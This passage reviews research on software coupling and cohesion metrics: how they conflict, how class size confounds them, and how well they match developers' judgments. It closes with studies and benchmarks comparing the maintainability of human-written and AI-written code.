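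The LCOM of 0 before the change is also misleading, because it is the best possible score even though method 4 shares nothing with the rest of the class. Sharma and Spinellis found other problems when they ran five LCOM variants on eight small test classes. In one of them, making a field static, so that all objects of the class share a single copy, raised LCOM from 0 to 1, although each method used the same fields as before. LCOM also gave its best score to an interface, which lists methods without containing any code for them. In 261 Java projects, 17% of about 90,000 classes and interfaces were interfaces or had no methods. A project's average cohesion could look better merely because it contains many of these.

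### How often cohesion metrics conflict

The four-method class might be an unusual case. Ó Cinnéide, Tratt and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental Assessment of Software Metrics Using Automated Refactoring*, measured how often such conflicts occur in real programs. They used Code-Imp, a tool that refactors Java code automatically. It offered 14 types of refactoring, such as moving a method or field to a superclass or merging two levels of an inheritance hierarchy.

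Code-Imp repeatedly picked a class and a refactoring at random, applied it, and recalculated five cohesion metrics, including TCC and LCOM5. It kept the refactoring if at least one metric improved and undid it otherwise. The researchers ran this on eight open-source programs totalling about 300,000 lines, for five days each or until a program had undergone more than 1,000 refactorings. They ended up with 3,453 refactorings. Five metrics form ten pairs, so there were 34,530 comparisons between two metrics:

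| Outcome for a pair of metrics | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Both improved, both worsened or both stayed the same | 45% |
| One changed and the other stayed the same | 17% |
| One improved and the other worsened | 38% |

The 38% is close to the figure expected from unrelated metrics. If the five metrics had risen and fallen independently of one another, at the rates the researchers observed, about 42% of the comparisons would have been conflicts. LCOM5 worsened in about half of the refactorings, even though every refactoring improved at least one measure of cohesion. Agreement varied widely between pairs of metrics. TCC had a rank correlation of 0.60 with a newer metric called LSCC, but only 0.21 with LCOM5 (after reversing LCOM5 so that higher means better).

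The selection rule accounts for part of the conflict. Ó Cinnéide and colleagues expected most random refactorings to make all the metrics worse, and Code-Imp discarded those, so the experiment left out many cases where the metrics would have agreed. The figure therefore describes edits someone might make to improve a cohesion score, and shouldn't be applied to edits in general. Most of the refactorings also involved inheritance, and one program that used little inheritance contributed only 13 of them.

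A second experiment suggests that small details of a metric's definition can matter a great deal. The researchers refactored JHotDraw, a graphics program, accepting only changes that improved a chosen metric for at least one class and worsened it for none. When they improved LSCC this way, TCC rose with it over 33 refactorings, with a correlation of 0.8. They then improved TCC, using versions of both metrics that count inherited methods and fields as part of a class. LSCC mostly fell over 91 refactorings, with a correlation of −0.8.

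Conflicts among five existing metrics don't show that nobody could devise a better one, so Ó Cinnéide and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that their results rule out a single unifying cohesion metric. But a project that sets a target for "cohesion" still has to choose a formula, and the choice will often determine whether an edit counts as an improvement. In JHotDraw, moving fields into a superclass that had no use for them improved the LSCC score, though the researchers say developers would regard this as harmful.

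### Links that leave no reference in the code

All the metrics so far are structural, meaning they count references in the program's text. They therefore miss the connection between the five files of the scattered payment program. Researchers have tried three other sources of evidence.

Semantic coupling is the similarity between the words in two parts of a program, taken from names and comments. A simple version counts the words in each file and compares the counts. Suppose the refund file contains "card" 4 times, "transfer" 4 times and "refund" 8 times, while the fee file contains "card" 3 times, "transfer" 3 times and "fee" 6 times. The cosine similarity of the two files is:

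$$\frac{4 \times 3 + 4 \times 3}{\sqrt{4^2 + 4^2 + 8^2} \times \sqrt{3^2 + 3^2 + 6^2}} = \frac{24}{72} \approx 0.33$$

Two files with no words in common would score 0. A tool could use this score to flag the scattered files as related, but it would miss the link if one programmer wrote "transfer" and another wrote "wire". Words that appear everywhere, such as "get" or "value", could also make unrelated files seem related.

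Stein, Etzkorn and colleagues note in *A New Suite of Metrics for Object-Oriented Software* that a team can calculate measures of this kind from requirements and design documents before the code exists, because the measures don't depend on the code's structure. *Using the Conceptual Cohesion of Classes for Fault Prediction in Object-Oriented Systems* applies the same idea inside a single class and tests the resulting measure on three open-source systems. The measure captured aspects of cohesion that existing metrics did not, and adding it to structural metrics improved predictions of which classes had faults.

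Logical coupling is how often developers change two files together. If eight of the last ten changes to the refund file also edited the fee file, the two are probably connected, even if nothing in the code suggests it. This is the most direct evidence of the problem with the scattered version. But a newly written program has no history, and a bulk edit, such as updating a copyright notice, makes unrelated files look connected. A link can also be absent from the history when overlooking it does the most damage. If a programmer adds gift cards and forgets to update the refund file, there is no record that the refund file should have changed too.

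Dynamic coupling describes which parts of a program call one another while it runs. Glasberg, El Emam and colleagues (2000), in *Validating Object-oriented Design Metrics on a Commercial Java Application*, describe the usual coupling metrics as static. In the central payment version, the file that takes the money looks up the charging procedure for the customer's payment type and runs whatever it finds. The file's text refers only to the central list. A recording of a run would show that the file also depends on the card procedure for card payments, and how often it calls that procedure. However, a recording covers only that run, so if no customer asked for a refund, no refund calls will appear.

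### Why class size complicates the metrics

Longer classes have more places to refer to other classes and more places where a programmer can make a mistake. CBO could therefore be higher in faulty classes even if coupling did not cause faults. Size also affects LCOM because it is calculated from pairs of methods, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of methods. A class with 4 methods that share no fields has an LCOM of 6, and one with 40 such methods has an LCOM of 780. In the Java projects that Sharma and Spinellis analysed, the median LCOM was 0, but one class with 6,893 methods scored more than 20 million. TCC and LCOM5 avoid this growth because they are ratios, though they may still be correlated with size.

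El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel (1999), in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics*, argued that size could account for much of the evidence in favour of such metrics. They illustrated the argument with 220 imaginary classes:

| | High coupling: faulty / not faulty | Low coupling: faulty / not faulty | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classes | 91 / 19 | 19 / 91 | 22.9 |
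| Large classes | 90 / 9 | 10 / 1 | 1 |
| Small classes | 1 / 10 | 9 / 90 | 1 |

The odds ratio is the odds of a fault in highly coupled classes divided by the odds in the others. Across all classes it is (91/19) / (19/91), or 22.9, but coupling appears harmful only because most of the highly coupled classes are large. About 91% of the large classes and 9% of the small ones are faulty, whether their coupling is high or low.

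El Emam and colleagues then looked for this effect in 174 C++ classes from a telecommunications framework, 70 of which had caused failures in use. Before they controlled for size, an increase of one standard deviation in CBO multiplied the odds of a fault by 1.39. After they added lines of code to the statistical model, the figure fell to 1.02. For LCOM, it fell from 1.33 to 1.11. None of the metrics they tested, including these two, still had a statistically significant association with faults after they controlled for size.

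The study covered only one system, and with 174 classes it could easily have missed a modest effect. When the same researchers reanalysed data from another system, with 32 classes, and controlled for size, several other design metrics were still associated with faults. They limited their conclusions to faults and made no claim about the effort needed to change the code.

Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, objected that size is not a confounder, because a confounder has to come causally before the metric and Evanco saw no reason to think that size does. Suppose a programmer decides that one class will deal directly with five outside payment services. The decision creates five links, and the code for handling them makes the class longer. If the extra length leads to faults, they are a consequence of the coupling, and holding length constant removes part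 of the effect being measured. If instead the class is both long and highly coupled because it has a lot to do, El Emam's correction is appropriate. A regression can give the same numbers in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which account is right.

Later work with more data has not resolved the question. In *Does class size matter?*, Tahir, Bennin and colleagues (2021) examined 23 Java systems with about 2.5 million lines of code. They split each metric's association with faults into a part that ran through class size and a part that did not. They report that size significantly mediated the association for CBO in 13 of the 23 systems and had less consistent effects for other metrics.

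For that result, the researchers counted size as a mediator only if the metric kept a significant association with faults after they accounted for size. In Xerces, a program for processing XML documents, size accounted for about 60% of CBO's association with the number of faults and the rest remained, so this counted as mediation. A measure of the number and complexity of a class's methods lost its significance once size was in the model, so they recorded no mediation, even though this is the pattern El Emam and colleagues had reported. The 13 systems are therefore better read as cases where CBO carried some information beyond size, which is more favourable to CBO than the 1999 result was. The other 10 don't show that size was unimportant.

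Whether to control for size depends on the question being asked. A team deciding which classes to inspect should check whether CBO improves on a line count, which is much simpler to explain. But a team deciding whether to reorganise its code could miss a benefit of the new design if it compared only files of equal length. Moving the payment types into a central file would shorten the refund file, and that is a benefit if shorter files have fewer faults.

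## Whether the metrics match developers' judgments

Researchers already use coupling and complexity metrics to judge AI-written code. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) uses class-level complexity and coupling to assess design quality. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a review, describes several studies that measured complexity, some of them to estimate how easy the code would be to understand or extend. Using the metrics this way makes sense only if they reflect what developers would conclude from reading the code.

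The evidence that any single metric tracks developers' judgments across ordinary code is weak. There is better evidence that many metrics together can predict those judgments, and that a single metric can find extreme cases, such as a class that almost everyone would call a mess. However, a study of extreme cases can make a metric look more useful than it is.

### Ratings of coupling and cohesion

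*An Empirical Study on the Developers' Perception of Software Coupling* (Bavota, Dit and colleagues, 2013) compared developers' ratings with four measures of coupling between pairs of classes. The structural measure counted calls from one class to the other, weighted by the number of parameters. The dynamic measure was based on calls during a run, the semantic measure on shared words, and the logical measure on files changed together.

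The code came from three open-source Java programs: ArgoUML, JHotDraw and jEdit. For each measure, the researchers took the two pairs of classes with the highest coupling in each program and the two with the lowest, which made 16 pairs per program. Raters could open both classes and the rest of the project, and they scored each pair from 1 (not coupled) to 5 (strongly coupled). Twelve of the programs' developers rated pairs from the program they had worked on. Another 64 people from outside the projects, 52 of them students, rated pairs from all three.

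The outsiders gave their highest scores to the pairs that the semantic measure had ranked highest. The table shows how many points higher, on average, they scored these pairs than the top-ranked pairs from each of the other measures.

| Program | Than structural | Than dynamic | Than logical |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArgoUML | 0.56 | 0.50 | 1.05 |
| JHotDraw | 1.10 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| jEdit | 1.53 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

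All nine differences are statistically significant. The programs' own developers also gave these pairs high scores, with medians between 4.5 and 5. Raters disagreed most often with the structural measure, especially about pairs whose scores on that measure indicated almost no coupling.

One pair of classes from ArgoUML helps explain why. ActionVisibilityPrivate and ActionVisibilityProtected do very similar jobs but never call each other. One of ArgoUML's developers wrote that they "have a very high coupling even if there is no cooperation between them", but only the semantic measure detected a link. The scattered payment program has the same kind of coupling. Some raters may also have been scoring how alike two classes looked, which is easier to see than whether changing one would require changing the other.

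The result rests on very few pairs, since each measure contributed only six highly coupled ones, two per program. With 64 raters, Bavota and colleagues could estimate the average score of those six pairs fairly precisely, but the ratings provide little information about the many pairs in between. In ArgoUML, the semantic measure counted 1.08 million pairs of classes as coupled, about 60% of all possible pairs, even after the researchers discarded the weakest similarities. Only about 2,000 of them scored above 0.9 on its scale from 0 to 1. A developer could reasonably look through the top of that list, but without a much higher threshold, the measure's classification of a typical pair would be nearly worthless.

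Selecting only extremes also makes a weak metric look better than it is. Suppose a metric and developers' ratings are both normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.3. If someone picks two classes at random, the one with the higher metric will also have the higher rating about 60% of the time. If one class instead comes from the top 1% on the metric and the other from the bottom 1%, the same metric will agree with the ratings about 88% of the time, because the comparison is much easier.

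Bavota and colleagues also tested the measures on whole programs. They removed the programs' division into packages, which are named groups of classes, and had a tool regroup the classes using one measure at a time. They then scored how close each result was to the original packages, from 0 (as far away as possible) to 1 (identical). The semantic measure averaged 0.60 and the structural one 0.53, so its advantage was modest in this test. The logical measure scored only about 0.04, mostly because the change history linked so few classes. In ArgoUML, it had information about roughly 180 of the 1.8 million pairs of classes.

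Studies of cohesion also favour measures based on meaning. Da Silva, Sant'Anna and Chavez surveyed 80 people from nine countries for *An Empirical Study on How Developers Reason about Module Cohesion* and found that developers judge a class's cohesion by its responsibilities, meaning the jobs it does. Conceptual cohesion metrics, which try to identify those responsibilities, captured the participants' view better than structural metrics, which count shared fields. Bavota and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Counsell and others, in which 24 IT professionals rated the cohesion of 10 classes. The ratings correlated with how densely the code was commented but not with class size. Comments may have helped the raters see what a class was for, or may have made the class look well kept. In the second case, an AI system could improve its cohesion ratings by writing more comments.

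### Changes that developers called improvements

Ratings in a survey can be casual, because the rater won't have to work with the code. Two groups of researchers instead looked at changes developers made to their own projects. A developer saves a set of edits as a commit, with a short message describing it. If the message says the edits reduce coupling, and the developer succeeded, a coupling metric should improve.

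Pantiuchina, Lanza and Bavota (*Improving Code*, 2018) found that more often than not the metrics don't match developers' judgments. AlOmar, Mkaouer and colleagues (*Do Design Metrics Capture Developers Perception of Quality?*, 2019) concluded that most of the metrics for cohesion, coupling and complexity do capture what developers intended. The table compares the two studies on three metrics they shared. LCOM5 (the Henderson-Sellers lack-of-cohesion metric) and CBO (coupling between objects) appear in the formulas above. WMC (weighted methods per class) adds up the cyclomatic complexity, or number of independent paths, of each method in a class.

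| | Pantiuchina and colleagues | AlOmar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 1,282 | 1,245 |
| Projects | 986, with no check on their quality | Drawn from 3,795 well-engineered projects |
| Which commits | Changed at most five Java files | Two tools both detected a refactoring |
| Which files | All changed files except tests | Only the refactored files |
| Correction for multiple tests | Yes | None reported |
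| LCOM5, in cohesion commits | No clear change (p = 1.00) | Improved (p = 0.035) |
| CBO, in coupling commits | No clear change (p = 0.10) | Improved (p = 0.040) |
| WMC, in complexity commits | Worsened (p < 0.01) | Improved (p = 0.006) |

(The p-values for the first study are for files that existed both before and after the commit.)

For cohesion and coupling, much of the disagreement comes from the statistics. Pantiuchina and colleagues guarded against chance findings with Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. AlOmar and colleagues ran 27 tests, each pairing a metric with a stated goal, and report no correction. They set the significance threshold at 0.005 in their methods section but use 0.05 in their conclusions. Their cohesion and coupling results all miss the stricter threshold. These results would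 also miss 0.05 after Holm's correction, even if it covered only the five tests on cohesion and coupling, because the smallest of those p-values would become 5 × 0.0346, or 0.17. Applied to all 27 tests, the correction would leave three significant improvements, all in complexity metrics.

There may still have been real changes in the other cases. Of the 27 p-values, 11 were below 0.05, whereas chance alone would produce one or two. Nine of those 11 were for improvements, though the typical improvement was small. The median LCOM5 fell from 28.1 to 25.9 on a scale where 100 is normally the worst score, and the median CBO fell from 1.19 to 1.00.

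Pantiuchina and colleagues report effect sizes, all of which they classify as negligible. Their effect size, Cliff's delta, compares the whole set of scores before the commits with the whole set afterwards. This makes it a harsh test. If every class lost exactly one dependency, but classes ranged from 0 to 50 dependencies to begin with, the two sets would overlap almost entirely and the effect would look negligible, even though the metric had registered every improvement. The share of modified classes whose score improved is more informative:

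| Goal in the commit message | Metric | Classes that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | LCOM5 | 26% |
| Cohesion | Similarity of words between methods | 40% |
| Coupling | CBO | 16% |
| Coupling | Number of distinct methods the class calls | 22% |
| Complexity | WMC | 13% |
| Readability | Model based on code structure | 28% |
| Readability | Model based on vocabulary | 38% |

These percentages probably understate how well the metrics work. A commit that separates one class from its neighbours may also involve small edits to the neighbours that wouldn't be expected to improve their scores. AlOmar and colleagues reduced this problem by measuring only refactored files. When Pantiuchina and colleagues compared their commits with 300 ordinary ones, LCOM5 and CBO changed more favourably in the commits that aimed to improve cohesion or coupling, but the difference was negligible or small. On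 these two metrics, both studies are therefore consistent with a small average improvement that most individual classes don't show. That could be enough to detect a trend over hundreds of commits, but a maintainer couldn't use it to judge whether a particular pull request had improved the design.

The studies do conflict about complexity, partly because they used different metrics. Suppose a method contains ten yes-or-no decisions in a row, and a developer moves five of them into a new method. The original method had a cyclomatic complexity of 11, and the two resulting methods have 6 each, so WMC, which sums these values, rises from 11 to 12. But the number of routes through the code falls from 2¹⁰, or 1,024, in the original method to 2⁵, or 32, in each of the resulting ones. AlOmar and colleagues included a count of such routes and a measure of nesting, and both improved. Pantiuchina and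 colleagues measured complexity only with WMC, which could only get worse when a developer split up a long method.

Their most extreme example is a commit to a plugin for the programming language Haxe. The developer extracted 42 methods from an 834-line method, with the stated aim of reducing cyclomatic complexity, but the WMC of the class rose from 25 to 173. Extracting 42 methods should raise WMC by only about 42, so the commit probably made other changes too. If many commits mixed refactoring with new features, that would also help explain why WMC worsened in this study but improved in the other, where the researchers kept only files with a detected refactoring.

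Some other mismatches reflect what the metrics leave out. One developer moved related methods into a class called TaskLoader to improve its cohesion. LCOM5 got 89% worse because the methods shared no fields with the existing ones. The word-based metric got 22% worse, which the researchers attribute to a lack of comments. Yet the methods worked with the same types of object as most others in the class. In another case, a developer wanted to be able to change one part of an app without touching another, so had the first part request an object from a separate method instead of constructing it directly. This added dependencies, so both coupling metrics got worse. Most of the coupling disagreements Pantiuchina and colleagues found were of this kind. The central version of the payment program can score worse on coupling for the same reason.

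A commit message is also imperfect evidence of good design. Developers may fail to achieve what they intended, in which case a metric that doesn't improve is correct. AlOmar and colleagues counted a lower score as an improvement for every goal, which is questionable for some goals. For example, a developer trying to make better use of inheritance may have good reason to add subclasses. Neither study had independent developers check whether the code had become better.

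### A restructuring that lasted

Anquetil and Laval (2011), in *Legacy Software Restructuring*, looked for a redesign that had lasted. They chose Eclipse, a tool for writing software, which its developers reorganised in two steps into a platform for building other applications. The new structure was still in use six years later. If experienced developers aim for low coupling and high cohesion, coupling should have fallen and cohesion should have risen.

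Average cohesion within packages instead fell from 0.099 to 0.087 after the first restructuring and to 0.081 after the second. In the second restructuring, outgoing coupling (the number of outside classes a package uses) rose in 75 packages, fell in 25 and stayed the same in 43. The pattern was much the same in the next release, which had no restructuring goal. Groups of packages that depended on one another in a circle also grew, the largest from 16 packages before the restructurings to 48 after.

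Anquetil and Laval noticed that cohesion fell partly because of its formula, which divides the number of links between a package's classes by the square of the number of classes. A package with 10 classes and 20 links scores 20/100, or 0.2. If it doubles to 20 classes and 40 links, it scores 40/400, or 0.1, although each class has as many links as before. Eclipse grew from 3,209 classes to 6,449 over the two restructurings.

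Anquetil and Laval regard outgoing coupling as free of this flaw because it is a simple count. But the count can also rise as a program grows, because there are more classes to depend on and its packages do more. The redesign could have left coupling lower than it would otherwise have been, and comparing a single program before and after can't rule this out. A design's survival is also weak evidence that it is easy to change, because it may have been kept only because other applications had come to depend on it. The study is a good reason to distrust these metrics as a record of whether a redesign succeeded, but it is much weaker evidence for Anquetil and Laval's broader view that the rule of high cohesion and low coupling, as existing metrics measure it, is "largely over-rated".

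### Predicting expert ratings from many metrics

Metrics match developers' judgments better in combination than individually. *Ghost Echoes Revealed* (2024) cites research that found at best a weak correlation between maintainability and individual metrics, such as lines of code and cyclomatic complexity. It also describes machine-learning models that combine metrics and largely match human labels.

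The strongest result of this kind is in *Human-level ordinal maintainability prediction based on static code metrics* (Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner, 2021). The researchers trained models on the consensus labels from their earlier dataset, in which professionals had rated 519 Java classes. The models predicted the labels about as well as an average human expert, with slightly better accuracy and mean squared error. *Replication and Extension of Schnappinger's Study on Human-level Ordinal Maintainability Prediction* (Bertrand, Ciappelloni and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the result using the public part of the dataset and a different tool to compute the metrics.

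Matching an average expert is easier than it sounds. The consensus label combines at least three ratings, so it contains much less individual error than a single expert's rating. If the reliability of a rating is 0.4, as in the earlier example, one expert's rating has a correlation of only 0.63 with the component that all raters share. A model that reached 0.7 would predict the panel's consensus better than the typical expert does, without any information about design that the experts lack. Such a model would still be useful for many purposes, because it costs almost nothing to run and gives the same answer every time.

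Accuracy figures for such models also need a baseline. Because 78% of the classes in the dataset counted as maintainable, a program that called every class maintainable would be right 78% of the time and would never find a bad class. Only 40 classes had the worst label, so a model could mislabel all 40 and still label about 92% of the dataset correctly. Anyone using such a model to screen AI-written code would need to know how many of those 40 it finds and how many good classes it wrongly flags.

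Schnappinger and colleagues found that simple metrics, such as the size of a class and its methods, were the most useful predictors. This may reflect a real advantage of small classes, which give a reader less to take in. But one of the five statements that raters responded to was that the class should be split up, which is close to saying that it is too long. Because the raters saw one class at a time, no model could have learned much about coupling from their labels.

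Bertrand and colleagues also set out to examine class size as a confounding factor. Comparing a model that uses all the metrics with one that uses only the line count would settle the question. If the two perform about equally well, the larger model mostly measures length. That would matter little for ranking existing human code, where long classes often do have problems, but it would matter more for code from an AI system that writes unusually short functions.

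### Complexity metrics and AI-written functions

Until recently, AI models wrote unusually short functions. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, collected 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C from open-source projects. They gave each function's description to three AI systems, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen. The AI-written functions had roughly half as many lines as the originals and half the cyclomatic complexity.

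The AI code scores better on the maintainability index, a formula that combines length, branching and the number of symbols in the code. Improta and colleagues attribute this to the code being shorter, not better engineered. The study didn't test whether the AI functions did the same job as the human ones, and some clearly did not. For example, DeepSeek's model returned nothing for 19,612 of the Python tasks. A function that leaves out error handling will also be shorter and less complex than one that includes it.

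Improta and colleagues then checked whether complexity metrics predict how many problems a static analyser will report. The metrics seemed to work fairly well before the researchers controlled for code size. The table shows the metrics' rank correlations with the number of reported defects in the human-written Java code.

| Metric | Before controlling for lines of code | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | about 0.49 | 0.13 |
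| Depth of nesting | about 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Halstead volume (based on the number and variety of symbols) | about 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Maintainability index | −0.51 | −0.01 |

The number of lines alone correlated at 0.55 with the number of defects, so a team that already counted lines would learn little more from these metrics. The pattern was similar for human code in the other two languages and for OpenAI's Java code. None of the metrics correlated above 0.21 with the number of security problems once the researchers controlled for size.

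The few stronger correlations that remained mostly reflect how the analysers work. In C, functions with more parameters had more problems in one category, with a correlation of 0.56 for human code. Most of those problems came from a rule that warns when two neighbouring parameters have the same type, which can't happen in a function with only one parameter. In DeepSeek's Python code, less complex outputs had more defects in another category, with a correlation of −0.45 for Halstead volume. This is probably because the model often wrote small, nearly empty classes, which have low complexity and trigger warnings. A team that used low complexity as a sign of quality would have rated some of the model's worst output highly.

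This study counted analyser warnings, which are not the same as developers' judgments. Almost half of the 429,247 defects reported in human Python code were violations of a single rule against using parts of a class that its author marked as internal. Improta and colleagues note that open-source projects commonly break this rule, often on purpose. The human code had more defects than DeepSeek's when this rule was included, but fewer when it was excluded. The researchers also examined functions in isolation, so the results provide little evidence about how well anyone had divided a program into files.

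The difference in length may already be disappearing. Improta and colleagues used their data to build CQBench, a benchmark of 27,346 tasks on which at least two of the three AI systems had produced several problems of the same kind. They tested Claude Opus 4.8, a model released in May 2026, on 600 of these tasks. Its functions were on average 99% as long as the human ones in Python, 95% in Java and 79% in C. The analysers reported 933 defects in its code and 947 in the human code. The tasks were chosen to be difficult, so these defect rates don't apply to ordinary programming. But if newer models write functions of about normal length, line counts and the metrics that depend on them will no longer favour AI code as they did in the main study. These measures will also be less useful for telling a model's better designs from its worse ones, unless the designs differ in length.

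## Later changes to the code as a test of its design

A developer who says the central payment program is better designed than the scattered one is predicting that it will be easier to change later. Someone can test that prediction by making the same changes to both programs and recording how many hours the changes take, how many defects they introduce or how often they fail. The result would be evidence even if reviewers disagreed about the designs and the worse one scored better on every metric. The comparison is fair only if both programs do the same job and programmers of similar skill change them.

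### Four versions of one system

In 2003, Simula Research Laboratory in Norway invited bids for a web-based system to track its empirical studies. It hired four consultancies, and each built its own version from the same specification. Two experienced engineers later judged how maintainable each version was, and Bente Anda ranked the versions using metrics adapted from Chidamber and Kemerer's.

In 2008 the laboratory replaced the platform that the systems ran on, so all four needed real changes. Six professional developers, each working alone, connected the systems to the new platform, replaced the login procedure and added a reporting feature. *Code smells as system-level indicators of maintainability* (Yamashita and Counsell, 2012) compared the hours and defects with the earlier rankings and with a count of code smells from two commercial tools.

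| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines, including comments and blanks | 8,205 | 26,662 | 5,768 | 9,942 |
| Rank by first expert (1 = most maintainable) | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Rank by second expert | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Rank by metrics | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Rank by number of smells | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Average hours for the changes | 84 | 131 | 59 | 63 |
| Average weighted count of new defects | 15 | 21 | 9.5 | 10 |
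| **Rank by outcome** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The abstract calls expert judgment the most accurate approach, but the study's own figures don't support this. Yamashita and Counsell sorted the systems into high, medium and low maintainability. The number of smells put three of the four in the right group, the experts and the metrics two each, and smells per line none. (The study reports these shares as kappas, but they are raw agreement. Corrected for chance, they would be about 0.64 for the number of smells, 0.20 for the experts and 0.27 for the metrics.)

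The experts still deserve some credit, because their written verdicts depended on which changes would come. They expected small changes to System C to be easy and large extensions to be unrealistic. The 2008 changes were small to medium, and C took the least effort to change. Ranking C third or fourth left that forecast out. The experts did less well with System A, which they expected to be the most maintainable if extensions stayed fairly small. Its developers found it confusing and easy to break. A also had the most code smells per line, so in this case the smells indicated a problem that the experts had underestimated.

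The number of smells ranked the systems well, probably in part because bigger systems contain more of them. Ranking the systems by lines of code alone would give C, A, D, B, which is correct except that A and D are swapped. Dividing smells by lines of code overcorrected for size and made the huge System B look best.

A comparison of only four systems can establish very little. Four systems have 24 possible orders, so a random ranking would match the outcome one time in 24, and the study compared several rankings, which makes a chance match more likely. The outcome rests on six pieces of work, two on System A, two on C, and one each on B and D. Each developer also repeated the changes on a second system, but the researchers left that round out because the first had taken about twice as long. The two developers on System A took 57 and 110 hours. If only the faster one had worked on it, A would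 have needed the fewest hours, as the experts predicted.

The interviews with the developers may be more useful than the rankings. In *Do code smells reflect important maintainability aspects?*, Yamashita and Moonen found that the developers talked most about whether a design was consistent, a factor the experts had not raised. In System D, a developer who had changed one class could change similar classes in the same way. In System A, classes meant to handle data access also did other jobs, and developers introduced faults because they assumed these classes handled only data access. Of the 13 factors the developers brought up, existing smell definitions fully covered one (duplicated code) and partly covered eight.

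System B also contained an assumption that caused problems only when the platform changed. Two widely used parts of the program required every identifier to be a whole number, but the new platform used text identifiers. One of the experts had warned in general terms that moving a system tends to expose undocumented requirements like this.

### The same task on human and agent code

The four Simula systems differed in many ways at once. CodeThread, a framework that Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, varies only who wrote the functions that a later change builds on. It works as follows:

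1. Take a task from an existing coding benchmark. It consists of a real project at some point in its history, an issue (such as a bug report or feature request), and tests that show whether someone has resolved the issue.
2. Delete the bodies of the relevant functions but keep their names and inputs. Have a language model describe what each function should do.
3. Have an AI agent write the bodies again. Keep the result only if it passes the tests that the original code passed and still fails the tests for the unresolved issue.
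4. Have the same agent resolve the issue twice, starting once from the human version and once from its own, and run the same tests on both results.

The researchers applied this to 1,377 tasks in ten programming languages, with four models that newer ones have since overtaken. Many tasks dropped out at step 3, and all four models got through it on only 406. Adding up the results for those tasks across the four benchmarks gives these totals:

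| Model | Resolved, on human code | Resolved, on agent code | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 216 (53.2%) | 191 (47.0%) | −6.2 |
| GPT-5 | 187 (46.1%) | 187 (46.1%) | 0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 212 (52.2%) | 173 (42.6%) | −9.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 217 (53.4%) | 192 (47.3%) | −6.2 |

The largest drop on any one benchmark was 13.1 points, for GLM on SWE-Bench Pro, where tasks often involve several files. On another benchmark, Claude scored 6.2 points higher on agent code, but that is a difference of one task out of the 16 shared tasks. Averaged over the models, the drop was about 8 points for refactoring tasks and 4 for bug fixes.

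Across all the tasks that each model could attempt, there were about 2,500 pairs of attempts, and the two outcomes differed in 454 of them. The agent succeeded only on the human code in 292 of those pairs (64.3%) and only on the agent code in 162 (35.7%). Some of these differences must be due to chance, because agents vary from run to run and each attempt happened only once. But chance should affect both sides about equally, so it would not produce such an uneven split. The net advantage of human code is 130 pairs, or about 5% of the total.

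Patel and colleagues looked for features that predicted which side won, using 405 of the 454 cases. The first version's complexity and size did not help, as the odds ratios for cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity (which penalises nesting), Halstead volume and line count were all between 0.92 and 1.03, where 1 means no association. The clearest predictor in the code was whether the agent had changed how a function checks its inputs or handles errors, with an odds ratio of 1.83 (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92) in favour of human code. That ratio would raise a 60% win rate for human code to 73%. Human code also won more often when the task was easier and when the follow-on edit to the agent code was longer.

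These features explain only a little of the pattern. The model's pseudo-R², a measure of fit from 0 to 1, was 0.069. An AI judge reviewed 262 of the cases where only the human version led to success and traced the failing test to the agent's earlier deviation in 20.6% of them.

Whether input and error handling is a matter of design is also debatable. Suppose the original refund function stops with an error for an unknown payment type, while an agent's version returns a refund of zero. If no existing test covers that case, both versions pass. But the next issue and its tests come from a project whose developers were used to the error. An agent building on the second version may then fail because the function behaves differently, even if the code is well organised. The comparison therefore favours human code, which may explain some of the gap.

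The experiment also provides almost no evidence about coupling and cohesion. The researchers measured neither, and agents had little opportunity to affect them. Agents filled in functions whose names, inputs and files someone had already chosen, so none had to decide between a central and a scattered design.

### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) leaves those decisions to the agent. It has 36 problems, each a series of three to eight requests called checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. The agent starts with no code and sees one request at a time. At each later checkpoint it gets its own earlier code, but not the conversation that produced it.

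One problem asks for a program that searches Python files. Later requests add support for JavaScript and C++, then searches based on code structure, then automatic fixes, and finally support for Go, Rust and Java. An agent that built assumptions about Python into every part of the program has to rewrite much of it at the second request and again at the fifth, while an agent that kept each language's details in a separate place avoids those rewrites.

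None of the 15 models tested in the first half of 2026 completed a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed 14.8% of checkpoints. This is a harsh measure of design, because a checkpoint counts as passed only if all the tests from earlier checkpoints still pass too. One uncorrected bug at the start can make every later checkpoint fail, even in a well-organised program. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints when only the tests for the new request were counted.

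The researchers also measured the code. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions:

$$\text{mass} = \text{cyclomatic complexity} \times \sqrt{\text{lines of code}}$$

$$\text{erosion} = \frac{\text{total mass of functions with complexity above 10}}{\text{total mass of all functions}}$$

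For example, a 100-line function with a complexity of 12 has a mass of 120. If the rest of the program is four 25-line functions, each with a complexity of 4 and a mass of 20, erosion is 120/200, or 0.6.

Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the histories of 473 open-source Python projects. Its average level was 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in the projects. The researchers also report that erosion rose five times as fast per step in the agents' code, but the steps are not comparable, because a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small new program, while a commit to a mature project may change a few lines.

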